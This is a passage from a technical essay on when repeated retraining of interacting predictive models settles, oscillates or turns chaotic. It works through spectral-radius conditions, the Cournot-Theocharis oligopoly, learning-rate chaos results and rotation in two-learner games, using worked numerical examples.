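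Mahrous and Di Pietro show how large the difference can be with a ring, in which each learner's data depend only on the model of the learner before it. With ten learners and a strength of 0.5, a deviation of one unit at the first learner becomes 0.5 at the second and 0.25 at the third. When it returns to the first, it is less than a thousandth of its original size. The spectral radius is 0.5 however many learners the ring contains. The older measure is 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, and grows with the number of learners. At this strength, it stays below 1, and so guarantees settling, only in rings of three or fewer learners.

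| Learners | Narang and colleagues' measure | Spectral radius of the reflexivity matrix | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, each affected only by its own model | 1.06 | 0.40 | settles |
| Seven, each affected equally by all seven models | 1.06 | 1.06 | diverges |
| Local lender and national bank | 1.07 | 0.78 | settles |
| Ring of ten | 1.58 | 0.50 | settles |

The newer test also has limits. The reflexivity matrix leaves out the signs of the effects, so the pair of music services that spirals inwards fails the test with a score of 1.1. No other calculation using only this matrix could fix the problem. For any reflexivity matrix with a spectral radius of 1 or more, a linear system whose effects are all positive and as large as the matrix allows does not settle. Some other systems with the same matrix do settle, and telling them apart requires knowing the signs.

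The result also depends on how the analyst divides the system into learners. Suppose a lender's model has two parameters, one for mortgages and one for credit cards. The best mortgage parameter moves by 1.5 for each unit of the card parameter, and the best card parameter moves by 0.2 for each unit of the mortgage parameter. Treated as one learner, the lender can react by up to 1.5 units per unit and fails the test. Treated as two learners with one parameter each, it has a spectral radius of √(1.5 × 0.2) = 0.55 and passes, although retraining produces the same sequence of models in both cases. An analyst can therefore sometimes obtain a guarantee by dividing a system into more learners.

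Both theorems also exclude the sudden jumps that cutoffs can cause, which Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for mixtures of past models allows.

### Surges on the way to equilibrium

A spectral radius well below 1 does not rule out a large disturbance first. Suppose a small trading firm's model reacts strongly to a large firm's, while the large firm ignores the small one. Each firm's effect on itself is 0.5, and the large firm's effect on the small one is 5, so the response matrix is

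[[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]].

Both eigenvalues are 0.5. If the small firm starts at its equilibrium and the large firm starts one unit above its own, their deviations develop as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Large firm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The large firm's error halves each round. The small firm magnifies that error fivefold before its own error starts to shrink, and its error takes six rounds to fall back below one unit. The surge cannot sustain itself because the small firm's error does not feed back into the large firm's.

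The convergence proof accounts for this by weighting the firms' deviations. Showing that the weighted distance shrinks by 40% a round here requires giving the small firm a weight 50 times the large firm's, so a deviation of 50 units at the small firm counts no more than one unit at the large firm. The proof therefore guarantees only that the small firm's deviation after t rounds is at most 50 × 0.6ᵗ, which allows large deviations in the early rounds.

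Narang and colleagues' stricter condition rules out such surges. It guarantees that the ordinary distance to equilibrium, with every learner weighted equally, shrinks in every round. An individual learner can still move away for a while, but only if the others move closer by enough to compensate. The two firms fail this condition, scoring 5.05 against a limit of 1. This older test rejects many systems that would settle, but unlike the newer one, it guarantees that the systems it accepts settle without an overall surge.

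Longer chains of influence can magnify errors at each link. In the surge that Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated with 100 learners, influence ran only from the learners at the end of a list to all those before them. They set its strength so that some deviations could grow up to fivefold in a single round. They suggest that finer properties of the matrix may predict such growth better than its spectral radius does, but leave this to future work.

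Surges are more dangerous when the response is non-linear. If the bounds hold only near the equilibrium, the guarantee also holds only there. A surge can carry the models out of that region before they settle, even though they would return to the equilibrium after any small enough disturbance.

### What the lower bound above 1 proves

Mahrous and Di Pietro's other theorem concerns systems with a spectral radius slightly above 1. It involves two widely separated equilibria that learners cannot tell apart using noisy data from a limited period. In the simplest case, a single learner deploys a model w and receives data with an average of s + 1.01w, where s is a hidden push of either +1 or −1. The learner knows everything except the sign of s.

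If s is +1, the model and the average agree only when w = 1 + 1.01w, which puts the equilibrium at −100. If s is −1, the equilibrium is at +100. To choose between them, the learner has to detect a difference of 2 in the average of data whose noise has a standard deviation of about 28. With one observation a round, even the best possible method would guess the sign of s wrongly at least 37.5% of the time after 50 rounds.

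A wrong guess about the sign increases the loss, though by less than you might expect from equilibria 200 units apart. The data follow the model almost one for one, so a model 100 units from its equilibrium is only one unit from its current best response. With a loss of half the squared error, this adds 0.5 a round. Choosing the midpoint, 0, adds the same loss whichever sign is correct, because it is 100 units from both equilibria. Any learner therefore has an expected excess loss of at least about 0.19 a round, averaged over the two possible signs, and at least about 9 over the first 50 rounds. As the spectral radius approaches 1, the equilibria move further apart, but the loss from a wrong guess stays the same because each unit of distance from equilibrium puts the model proportionally less far from its best response. The noise also grows in this construction, so the sign takes longer to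 find.

Loss grows linearly only for this limited period. With enough observations, a learner could average out the noise and choose the right equilibrium, even though ordinary retraining would diverge. Separate ownership cannot be the cause of the loss, because the proof also holds for a central learner. Coupling cannot be the cause either, because the theorem also covers the single learner above.

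Crossing the threshold may not be the cause. Replacing 1.01 with 0.99 leaves the equilibria at +100 and −100, with the signs exchanged. A model 100 units from its equilibrium is still one unit from its best response, the noise is the same, and each step of the argument still holds. A learner just below the threshold therefore has the same linear loss over the same 50 rounds. This does not contradict the finite total loss proved for systems below 1, because that proof assumes exact refitting without noise. Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge that their two theorems make different assumptions about noise.

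The behaviour of retraining does change at 1. At 0.99, each round of exact refitting brings this learner 1% closer to its equilibrium, and at 1.01 each round takes it 1% further away. That change is the main reason to treat 1 as a threshold, and the lower bound adds little. The bound is better read as a warning that strong feedback and noisy data can make an equilibrium hard to find, whether the value is above or below 1.

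### Networks in which learners cooperate

A reflexivity matrix represents a network, with an entry above zero wherever one learner can affect another. *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (Wang, Yau and Wai, 2023) studies learners linked by two networks. A learner's data depend on its own model and those of its neighbours in the population network, while learners partly cooperate during training through the agent network. The paper gives a condition, related to the strength of cooperation, under which a stable equilibrium exists, and shows that a distributed form of stochastic gradient descent finds the equilibrium under the same condition.

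Cooperation that makes models more alike can stop learners' errors from growing in opposite directions, but not from growing in the same direction. When two learners have own effects of 0.5 and cross-effects of −0.6, their errors grow by 10% a round in opposite directions. If the learners average their models after each refit, those errors cancel, and any shared error shrinks by 90% a round. With cross-effects of +0.6, the shared error grows by 10% a round instead, and averaging has no effect on it.

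Wang, Yau and Wai also relate changes in the equilibrium to each learner's centrality, a measure of its position in the network. In the ring of ten, a permanent one-unit rise in the first learner's data raises that learner's equilibrium model by about 1, the second's by 0.5 and the third's by 0.25. If every learner affected every other equally, the other nine models would all change by the same amount.

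It is less clear whether their condition is exact. Mahrous and Di Pietro describe it as necessary and sufficient for a model with linear responses and squared loss, but the abstract of *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* claims only sufficient conditions. An exact condition is possible in principle for a linear model, because the eigenvalues of the signed response matrix determine whether retraining settles, but not for general losses when only upper bounds on the effects are known.

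### When weak links are enough

In the retraining theory, sufficiently weak coupling is harmless. Two learners with own effects of 0.9 settle if their cross-effects are both smaller than 0.1 in size. As the cross-effects weaken, the pair behaves more like two separate learners. An older result from control engineering seems to point the other way. It concerns adaptive controllers, which adjust their settings while they run because their designers do not know exactly how the machinery will react. *Decentralized adaptive control of interconnected systems* (Ioannou, 1986) shows that a large system divided into subsystems, each with its own adaptive controller, can become unstable however weak the connections between the subsystems are.

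The two results are compatible if the controllers have no margin of stability. For example, if two learners each have an own effect of exactly 1, their errors neither grow nor shrink when each is alone. Adding cross-effects of 0.01 raises the spectral radius to 1.01, and any positive cross-effects would raise it above 1. With own effects of 0.9, the same cross-effects give a spectral radius of only 0.91, so errors still shrink. The retraining theorems exclude the first case because learners whose own effects reach 1 fail the theorems' conditions even without coupling.

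The comparison is only an analogy, since real adaptive controllers are non-linear and Ioannou's systems also contain disturbances. His result shows that weakly connected controllers can fail, but not that they usually do. It also does not by itself show that every controller in an unstable scheme would have been stable alone.

Control engineers responded by changing the controllers. Praly and Trulsson (1986) credit Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic with showing in 1985 that classical adaptive controllers can lead to instability, and with a remedy, the σ-modification. It adds a leak term to the update rule that keeps pulling each setting back towards a fixed value. The penalty that Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest, which keeps a new model close to a reference model, works in much the same way. In the toy pair with a spectral radius of 1.01, adding 2% to the curvature of both losses lowers the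 radius to 0.99.

Such remedies can reduce accuracy. For subsystems whose outputs respond to control with little lag, Ioannou gave conditions under which new controllers keep errors within fixed limits. He could guarantee that tracking errors disappear only when there were no disturbances and no connections between subsystems.

The need for a margin also limits how far the retraining guarantees apply to large neural networks. Both theorems require the loss to have curvature in every direction, but many different settings of a network's parameters can fit the same data equally well, so the loss has no curvature in some directions. Drift in those directions is harmless if the network's predictions stay the same. If drift changes predictions on cases that are rare in today's data, it can change how people behave in those cases, and therefore the data that every other learner retrains on.

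## How the number of learners and the timing of retraining cause oscillation

Adding learners to a shared environment can remove even a comfortable margin of stability, because the learners' effects on one another add up. The simplest case comes from economics. In a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, several firms sell the same good, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Theocharis (1960) studied what happens when each firm repeatedly chooses the output that would be most profitable if its rivals produced the same amount as last time. According to Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012), he found that the equilibrium is stable with two firms, that three firms oscillate around it, and that it is unstable with more than three.

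### Why the third firm matters

Suppose that the price of the good is 130 minus total output and that each unit costs 10 to make. A firm that produces q while its rivals together produce R earns q(120 − R − q), which is largest at

q = (120 − R)/2.

The firm therefore cuts its output by half a unit for every unit that its rivals add. If two firms start at 30 each, they move to 45, then 37.5, then 41.25, and approach the equilibrium of 40. With three firms, the equilibrium is 30 each. If they start at 25, each sees its rivals producing a combined 50 and moves to 35. Each then sees its rivals producing 70 and goes back to 25, and the cycle repeats forever.

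In general, if all n firms are d units above equilibrium, the combined total of each firm's rivals is (n − 1)d too high, so each firm moves to (n − 1)d/2 below equilibrium. Every round multiplies a shared error by −(n − 1)/2.

| Firms | Equilibrium output of each | Factor per round | Shared error, round by round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.13, … |
| 3 | 30 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |
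| 4 | 24 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.38, … |
| 5 | 20 | −2 | 1, −2, 4, −8, … |

Only the error that the firms have in common can grow. Errors that cancel out shrink. If one firm produces one unit too much and another one unit too little, total output is right, and both firms halve their errors every round, however many competitors they have.

The limit of three comes from the reaction of −1/2, which comes from straight-line demand and constant costs. According to *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* by Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz, the Swedish economist Tord Palander had already given a more general condition in 1939: the number of rivals times the size of each firm's reaction must be below 1. If firms reacted by only a tenth of a unit, ten of them could settle.

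Firms cannot produce negative amounts, so the swings cannot grow forever. Cánovas and colleagues added this limit to the model. In the example with four firms, an initial output of 25 each, one unit too high, leads to growing swings until all four stop producing in the ninth round. Each firm then alternates between 60 and 0. For five or more firms with equal costs, Cánovas and colleagues proved that every start ends in such a cycle unless total output exactly equals its equilibrium value. (The formula gives a negative price in the rounds of high output, so the exact size of the cycle means little.) If costs differ, some firms may stop producing permanently, leaving a smaller market that settles. In one of their examples, three high-cost firms and one low-cost firm start from zero, and eventually only the low-cost firm produces.

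The firms' rule is a form of repeated retraining. Each firm is a learner whose model is a single number, its planned output, which it refits every round to the latest market data. The response matrix has zeros on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. If one of three learners is off by d and the other two stay at equilibrium, its next refit removes the whole error. If all three are off by d, each makes the full correction implied by its data, and all three land at −d. Their errors never shrink, even though each learner would do as well as any learner could in a test that held the other two fixed.

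In this example, all the cross-effects have the same sign and no learner affects itself, so dropping the signs leaves the spectral radius at (n − 1)/2. Mahrous and Di Pietro's condition, which rejects some stable pairs of learners, is therefore exact here.

### Retraining in turn

Three learners overshoot because each corrects the whole shared error at the same time. If they instead retrain in turn, and each waits for data that reflect the previous learner's new model, they settle. In the table, all three start one unit too high. The last column is the sum of their squared errors plus the square of their summed error.

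| Refit by | Errors of learners 1, 2 and 3 | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1, 1, 1 | 12 |
| learner 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| learner 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| learner 3 | −1, 0, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| learner 1 | −0.25, 0, 0.5 | 0.38 |
| learner 2 | −0.25, −0.125, 0.5 | 0.34 |
| learner 3 | −0.25, −0.125, 0.19 | 0.15 |

This works because a learner's best response is the value that minimizes the measure in the last column while the other learners stay fixed. A learner that refits alone therefore lowers the measure, or leaves it unchanged if it has nothing to correct. When all three refit at once, each chooses the value that would be best if the other two stayed fixed, and the measure starts and ends at 12.

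Whether output settles in this market depends on how many firms refit at the same moment, not on the total number of firms. A hundred firms that refit in turn would settle, just as three would, but a hundred that refit together would multiply a shared error by −49.5 every round. Firms that refit in pairs also settle. Suppose four firms start one unit too high. If the first two refit together, then the last two, and each pair refits once more in the same order, all four end up a quarter of a unit too low. Groups of three are the borderline case, and larger groups do not settle.

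When learners retrain in turn, each has to train on data collected after the previous one deployed its new model. If three learners deploy on different days but train on the same snapshot, they still end up at −1, −1 and −1. Waiting for fresh data takes time, since three learners need three batches before each has refitted once.

Learners might instead try to anticipate the cycle. Puu (2006), in *Rational expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis problem*, showed that firms in this market cannot learn to predict one another's actions correctly, as economists often assume they can. A case with three learners illustrates the difficulty. Suppose they notice that their data repeat every two rounds, and each trains on the data from two rounds ago because it expects them to return. Each new shared error is then the negative of the error two rounds earlier. The errors run 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and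 so on, so the cycle now takes four rounds instead of two.

Staggering does not prevent every kind of instability. In the pair of music services whose promotions reinforce each other, each service has an effect of 0.5 on itself and 0.6 on the other. Suppose both start one unit above equilibrium and refit in turn. The first moves to 1.1 units above equilibrium, the second to 1.16, the first to 1.25 and the second to 1.33. Staggering does not help here because neither service is overshooting; each correctly follows data that are moving away from equilibrium.

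For a pair with own effects of 0.5, simultaneous retraining settles if the product of the two cross-effects is between −0.75 and 0.25. If the two retrain in turn, the range is −2.25 to 0.25. The upper limit, which applies to reinforcing loops, is unchanged, but the pair can settle with three times as much opposing feedback. Retraining in turn would halve the errors of the earlier pair with cross-effects of 0.9 and −0.9, which spiralled outwards, in every full round.

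Some learners also settle only if they retrain together. One example is a pair with the response matrix [[−0.5, 0.7], [−0.7, −0.5]], in which both learners' predictions are self-negating. Retraining together shrinks the errors by 14% a round. If the learners take turns, the errors grow by about 30% each time both have retrained. An owner who does not know the signs of the effects therefore cannot assume that a staggered schedule is safer.

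### Smaller steps towards the best response

Learners can also avoid overshooting by moving only part of the way to their best response. If each of Theocharis's n firms moves a fraction s of the way, each round multiplies a shared error by 1 − s(n + 1)/2. Three firms that go halfway remove a shared error in one round. Nine firms settle only if they go less than 40% of the way. If firms adjust continuously instead of in rounds, the equilibrium is stable for any number of firms.

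In Piliouras and Yu's model of prediction, many learners take small steps, and all of them predict the same outcome from the same features. Each learner i has an influence parameter, λᵢ, which is the amount the outcome falls when that learner raises its prediction by one unit. They suggest the example of hedge funds that forecast a price, where each fund's influence is determined by the capital it trades with. The sum of the influences is L.

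With two features, a model consists of two weights that cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so a single number p describes it, with weights p and 1 − p. The learners use a method called exponentiated gradient descent. In each round a learner measures how steeply its loss rises with each weight, multiplies the weight by e raised to the power of minus η times that slope, and then rescales both weights so that they add up to 1 again. The number η is the learning rate. If all the learners have the same p, the whole system follows one equation:

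p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(u(p − v))).

Here v is the equilibrium and u is the pace of the updates, which rises with both the learning rate η and the total influence L. In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, v is 0.7 and u is 20η(1 + L), so u is 1 + L when η is 0.05.

The equation looks simpler in terms of the log-odds of p, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each round subtracts u(p − v) from the log-odds. Near the equilibrium of 0.7, a small error δ in p corresponds to an error of δ/0.21 in the log-odds, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The update subtracts (1 + L)δ from that. Converting back to p gives

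new error = [1 − 0.21(1 + L)] × old error.

The factor in brackets plays the same role as c for a single learner and −(n − 1)/2 for Theocharis's firms. Errors near equilibrium die out if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires L to be below about 8.5. If each learner has an influence of 1, the system settles with eight learners but not with nine.

| Learners with influence 1 | Factor per round | Behaviour |
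|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | steady approach |
| 4 | −0.05 | almost immediate correction |
| 8 | −0.89 | alternation that slowly dies out |
| 9 | −1.10 | lasting alternation between about 0.57 and 0.83 |
| 14 | −2.15 | irregular swings, which Piliouras and Yu report as chaos |

Each of the nine learners would settle if the other eight stayed frozen, since its own factor would then be 0.58. So the model reproduces Theocharis's result with cautious learners, and their caution only raises the number of learners at which they fail to settle. If the learners refitted completely each round, the factor would be −L, so even one learner with an influence of 1 would alternate forever.

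The remedy, taking turns, is also the same. In an approximation that holds near equilibrium, if nine learners each start one unit too high and take their small steps one at a time on fresh data, their summed error falls from 9 to 0.2 once each has taken one step. If they all retrain at once, it becomes −9.9. As with Theocharis's firms, each step taken alone lowers a certain measure, so any number of such learners would return to equilibrium from small errors if they took turns.

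### From alternation to chaos

With nine, ten or eleven learners, the shared model settles into alternating between two values. As the total influence grows further, that cycle becomes unstable and more complicated patterns follow. Piliouras and Yu prove that Li–Yorke chaos eventually appears.

Their proof shows indirectly that the uncountable set of starting points required by the definition exists. It relies on a path that crosses the equilibrium and, three rounds after its start, is further out on the original side than where it began. The simulated equation has such a path when L = 19. From 0.95 the model drops to 0.113, jumps to 0.99994 and then falls only to 0.975, which is above the starting value. If a continuous rule maps an interval into itself, a path like this implies that some other starting point returns to itself after exactly three rounds. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved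 in 1975 that a cycle of three implies cycles of every other length and an uncountable set of the kind that defines chaos.

This argument does not apply to the case that Piliouras and Yu simulated, with L = 14. Their equation implies that after the first few rounds the model alternates between above and below 0.7, so it can never settle into a cycle of three rounds. Only the size of the swings is irregular. The simulation is numerical evidence that chaos begins at a lower influence than the proof covers. The irregular pattern also persisted when the learner estimated the slope of its loss from small samples.

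Piliouras and Yu took the core of the argument from research on traffic. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses a large population of drivers who choose between two roads every day and gradually shift towards whichever was faster. Its equation is the same as Piliouras and Yu's, with p as the share of drivers on the first road. The number of drivers takes the place of total influence, because more drivers mean a larger difference in travel times for the same imbalance. For any learning rate, there is a number of drivers above which traffic no longer settles.

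But chaos requires some asymmetry. Chotibut and colleagues show that if the equilibrium is an even split between the roads, the system goes from a stable equilibrium to a cycle of two and never becomes chaotic, no matter how many drivers there are. The same must hold for the prediction model when its equilibrium is exactly 1/2, which is the case if the two features have the same variance and the same relationship to the outcome. Piliouras and Yu's theorem is stated without this exception, but the lemma used to prove the cycle of three covers only the asymmetric case. In the symmetric case, learners can still oscillate so widely that nearly all the weight moves back and forth between the two features.

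An auditor who checked only the learners' average behavior over many rounds would miss these oscillations. Each round moves the log-odds by an amount proportional to the model's deviation from equilibrium, and since the log-odds stay within limits, those deviations must average out to zero. Nine learners that alternate between 0.57 and 0.83 average 0.70, the equilibrium value, yet their average loss is about 8% higher than at equilibrium. The difference can be larger on the roads. With two equal roads and very heavy traffic, almost everyone ends up on the same road each day, and the average travel time approaches twice its equilibrium value.

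### Do more learners bring chaos?

Piliouras and Yu write that chaos inevitably occurs as the number of learners increases, no matter how cautious each one is. In slides about the paper, they apply this to credit scoring and say that more banks lead to chaos. This conclusion depends on two assumptions that are easy to miss.

In the equation, adding learners changes the factor only if it changes their total influence, L. If three learners with an influence of 1 each split into 30 with an influence of 0.1 each, L stays at 3 and the factor stays at 0.16. A new hedge fund adds to L if it brings new capital to the market, but not if it only attracts investors from existing funds. A new bank that takes over some of another bank's customers may also change little. In Theocharis's market, the number of firms matters because each new firm reacts to its rivals as strongly as the existing ones do. If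 reactions weakened in proportion to the number of firms, there would be no critical number of firms.

The predictions must also be self-negating. Traffic fits this assumption, but the standard credit example does not, because higher interest rates move the outcome towards the prediction. Reversing the sign of the influence in the formula gives a factor of 1 − 0.21(1 − L). Errors then shrink steadily when the influence is weak, and when L is above 1 they grow in one direction until the model reaches a limit. The learners do not oscillate in either case. The number of banks alone does not make the theorem relevant to them, but it would be relevant if they produced a self-negating effect in some other way. This could happen if they all rated the same group as safe and lent it more than it could repay.

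In the chaotic simulation, a one-unit rise in every learner's prediction lowers the outcome by 14 units. Feedback this strong is possible when a small imbalance causes a jam or when many traders rush to sell, but it is very strong for most prediction problems.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends the traffic result to a wider family of learning rules, so the threshold is not specific to one formula. But other rules can give different results. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025) compared three rules that become identical when the steps are infinitely small, and found that with finite steps they can behave very differently, even in simple games with two players and two options. Piliouras and Yu leave open whether their threshold holds for other algorithms and other distribution maps. In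 *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied randomly generated games, where the players' aims may conflict, and found that the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks to nothing as players are added.

### Learners that differ

The chaos proof gives all the learners the same initial model and learning rate, so they behave as a single learner. This is enough to prove Li–Yorke chaos because the definition requires only an uncountable set of starting points, and identical starts provide enough of them. But real learners would almost never begin with identical models, so the theorem alone does not show what they would do.

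In the simulated case, different starting points do not matter in the long run. Each round, every learner's log-odds change by the sum of two amounts. One depends on the models' combined influence and is the same for all learners, so it leaves the gap between any two of them unchanged. The other depends on the learner's own distance from 0.7 and always narrows the gap, by up to a quarter of its size. For example, two learners with an influence of 7 each that start at 0.2 and 0.6 move to 0.96 and 0.99 after one round, then to 0.30 and 0.63, then to 0.95 and 0.98. They keep swinging, but after six rounds the gap in log-odds has shrunk from 1.79 to 0.77. The learners gradually come to move together, and coupling then produces the same irregular path as the single learner's.

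Differences in learning rate matter more. With influences of 1 and learning rates of 0.05, nine learners cannot settle. If one of them halves its rate, small errors die out, though very slowly. The same number of learners can therefore be stable or unstable, depending on how many have lower rates.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved the most general results for such mixtures, again for drivers choosing between two roads, who can have different initial preferences and learning rates. If every rate is below 8, on a scale that includes the total traffic, the drivers settle. The threshold comes from the case of an even split and equal rates, where each update multiplies a small error by 1 − a/4. Here a is the rate, and the factor reaches −1 at a = 8. They also show that if the equilibrium is uneven and all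 the rates become large enough, chaos follows despite the differences between drivers. The theorem does not cover a population in which some drivers speed up while others stay slow. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites work in which complex behaviour persists even when the drivers adjust their learning rates over time.

Unlike Piliouras and Yu's learners, these drivers never become identical. Each driver has no model of their own to fit and reacts only to the difference between the roads, so nothing reduces the gap between one driver's preferences and another's. When the drivers settle, their initial preferences determine which of infinitely many equilibria they reach, all with the same total traffic on each road.

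Theocharis's result also changes when firms use different rules. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) combines his short-sighted firms with firms that always produce the equilibrium output or that correctly foresee what the others will do, and treats his limit of three as a special case. Suppose four short-sighted firms each produce one unit more than their equilibrium amount. On their own, they would each overshoot to 1.5 units below it. If a fifth firm foresees their output, it produces 2 units less than its own equilibrium amount. Each of the other four then faces rivals whose combined output is only one unit too high, so it moves to just 0.5 units below equilibrium, and the market settles with five firms when it would not have with four. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) similarly finds that, among firms with different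 decision rules, more competitors can widen the range of conditions under which the equilibrium is stable.

Unlike their chaos theorem, Piliouras and Yu's convergence theorem applies to learners that differ. It allows any number of features, different learning rates and any starting models that give some weight to every feature. For fixed influences, there is a positive rate η* such that the learners converge to the stable equilibrium if no learning rate exceeds η*. The ratio between the fastest and slowest rates must stay within a bound chosen in advance. The theorem also has technical conditions, for example that no feature may be an exact combination of the others. The proof uses a quantity that decreases when the learners move in infinitely small steps, and shows that it still decreases when the steps are small but finite.

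The theorem guarantees that a safe rate exists but does not give learners a practical way to find it. In the simulated case, small errors die out if η(1 + L) is below 0.476. For 100 learners with an influence of 1 each, the rate would have to be below 0.0047, about a tenth of what Piliouras and Yu used. A learner that picked a safe rate when it had seven competitors would need to lower it as others arrived, which would require knowing their total influence. Lowering the rate on a fixed timetable does not solve the problem either. Chotibut and colleagues show that a system with many participants can go through a very long chaotic period before a shrinking rate becomes small enough. If the number of participants keeps growing, even slowly, that period may never end.

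## Cycles between learners with opposed aims

Learners that overshoot a shared target settle if they take small enough steps, because each step then lowers a quantity they share. Learners with opposed aims may have no such quantity, so smaller steps may only make them circle more slowly. In spam filtering, for example, the sender's model learns which wording gets past the filter, the filter learns from the messages that arrive, and every gain for one is a loss for the other.

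### One loss and two losses

A learner that takes small enough steps down one fixed loss lowers that loss with every step. It therefore cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier model would raise the loss again. This argument fails when two learners have different losses, because a step that lowers one learner's loss can raise the other's.

The simplest example is f = xy. Let x measure how informal the spam is (negative values mean formal) and let y measure how heavily the filter penalises informality (negative values mean that it penalises formality). The sender adjusts x to make xy small, and the filter adjusts y to make it large. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both learners move by half the slope each round,

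x′ = x − 0.5y and y′ = y + 0.5x.

Suppose they start with informal spam and a neutral filter.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, x | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.44 | −1.19 | −1.83 |
| Filter, y | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.5 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| Distance from equilibrium | 1 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 1.95 |

The filter learns to penalise informal messages, the sender switches to formal ones, and the filter then has to unlearn its rule. The models spiral away from the equilibrium at x = 0 and y = 0.

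Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never reverse it, and the path becomes a closed circle only when the steps are infinitely small. If each learner moves by η times the slope, every round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.5, a full turn around the equilibrium takes between 13 and 14 rounds and multiplies the distance by about 4.5. With η = 0.1, a turn takes 63 rounds and increases the distance by 37%, and with η = 0.01 it takes 628 rounds and increases it by 3%.

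Taking turns makes any number of Theocharis's firms settle, but it helps only partly here. If the filter updates only after each change in the sender's wording, the spiral stops growing, but the cycle continues forever, with the distance staying between 0.89 and 1.15.

The models can settle if extremes also raise each learner's own loss. Very odd wording sells less, and a very strict filter blocks legitimate mail. Suppose these effects add 0.05x² to the sender's loss and 0.05y² to the filter's. The pair then spirals inwards if η is below about 0.2. Either learner could use any η up to 20 if the other stayed fixed, so the other's retraining makes the largest safe step about a hundred times smaller.

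### Separating rotation from descent

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, gave a general method for separating the two kinds of motion. They list the slope of each learner's loss with respect to its own parameters, which gives the joint gradient. The sender's loss is xy and the filter's is −xy, so their joint gradient is (y, −x). Its derivative is the matrix H that records how each slope changes when each parameter moves, here [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. Any such matrix splits in exactly one way into

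H = S + A, with S = (H + Hᵀ)/2 and A = (H − Hᵀ)/2,

where Hᵀ is H mirrored across its diagonal. S is symmetric, so it equals its own mirror image. A is antisymmetric, so mirroring it reverses every sign.

If A is zero everywhere, the joint gradient is the slope of a single function, and the learners descend that function together as one learner would. Game theorists call this a potential game. If S is zero everywhere, the learners have no such function to descend. Balduzzi and colleagues call this a Hamiltonian game, after the equations for mechanical systems without friction. With infinitely small steps, half the squared length of the joint gradient stays constant, as energy does in those systems. For the sender and the filter, this quantity is (x² + y²)/2, which is why they circle. In most games, both A and S are nonzero.

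Opposed aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for rotation. If one learner's loss is x² + y² and the other's is −(x² + y²), each gains exactly what the other loses, but A is zero. The first learner goes to 0 and the second moves away from 0 without limit, and neither reacts to the other. Learners with losses x(y − b) and −(x − a)y circle around the point (a, b), although their losses do not cancel out. Rotation requires the learners' slopes to react differently to each other, and it is purest when the reactions are equal in size and opposite in sign.

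When the retraining loss is half the squared error, H is the identity matrix minus the response matrix. Splitting H into S and A shows which unstable pairs smaller steps can stabilize. In the pair of music services that spirals outwards with cross-effects of 0.9 and −0.9, S is 0.5 in every direction, so each service reduces its own error, and only the rotation makes them overshoot. They settle if each moves less than 94% of the way to its best response at each step. When both cross-effects are 0.6, A is zero and S is −0.1 for an error that the services share, so that error grows however small the steps are.

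Rotation can also help errors shrink. In the pair where the small service restrains the large one, S is negative for the large service's own error, so that error would grow if the small service stayed fixed. Rotation transfers the error to the small service, where it shrinks. Balduzzi and colleagues leave such mixed cases aside.

Their remedy, symplectic gradient adjustment, uses A to turn each step towards the equilibrium. In the spam example with η = 0.5, a full-strength adjustment makes the distance shrink by 29% a round instead of growing by 12%. They also tested it on a small generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial data and the other tries to tell them from real data. Ordinary simultaneous steps failed completely, while the adjusted ones converged quickly. But each learner's adjustment depends on the other learner's slope. An engineer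 who trains both networks can compute both slopes, while the owner of a spam filter doesn't know the sender's.

### Rotation without an opponent

A single performative learner can also rotate, because the loss it minimizes is not fixed. Each retraining step lowers the loss on the current data, but deploying the new model changes that data.

Take a music service that predicts demand for two genres, and let w₁ and w₂ be the distances of its predictions from equilibrium. Demand for each genre follows its own prediction one for one. Promoting the first genre also brings listeners to the second, while promoting the second draws them away from the first, again one for one. Demand for the first genre is then w₁ − w₂ and demand for the second is w₁ + w₂. The service overestimates the first by w₂ and underestimates the second by w₁, so a small step towards the data gives

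w₁′ = w₁ − ηw₂ and w₂′ = w₂ + ηw₁.

These are the equations of the sender and the filter. If the loss is half the squared error, then apart from noise, the service's loss on the data it produces is (w₁² + w₂²)/2. A Hamiltonian game conserves this quantity. With infinitely small steps, the service always reduces its error on the data it has, but its loss on the data it produces never changes. If it knew how listeners respond, it could descend the loss on the data that each model would produce, and would go straight to equilibrium.

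### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

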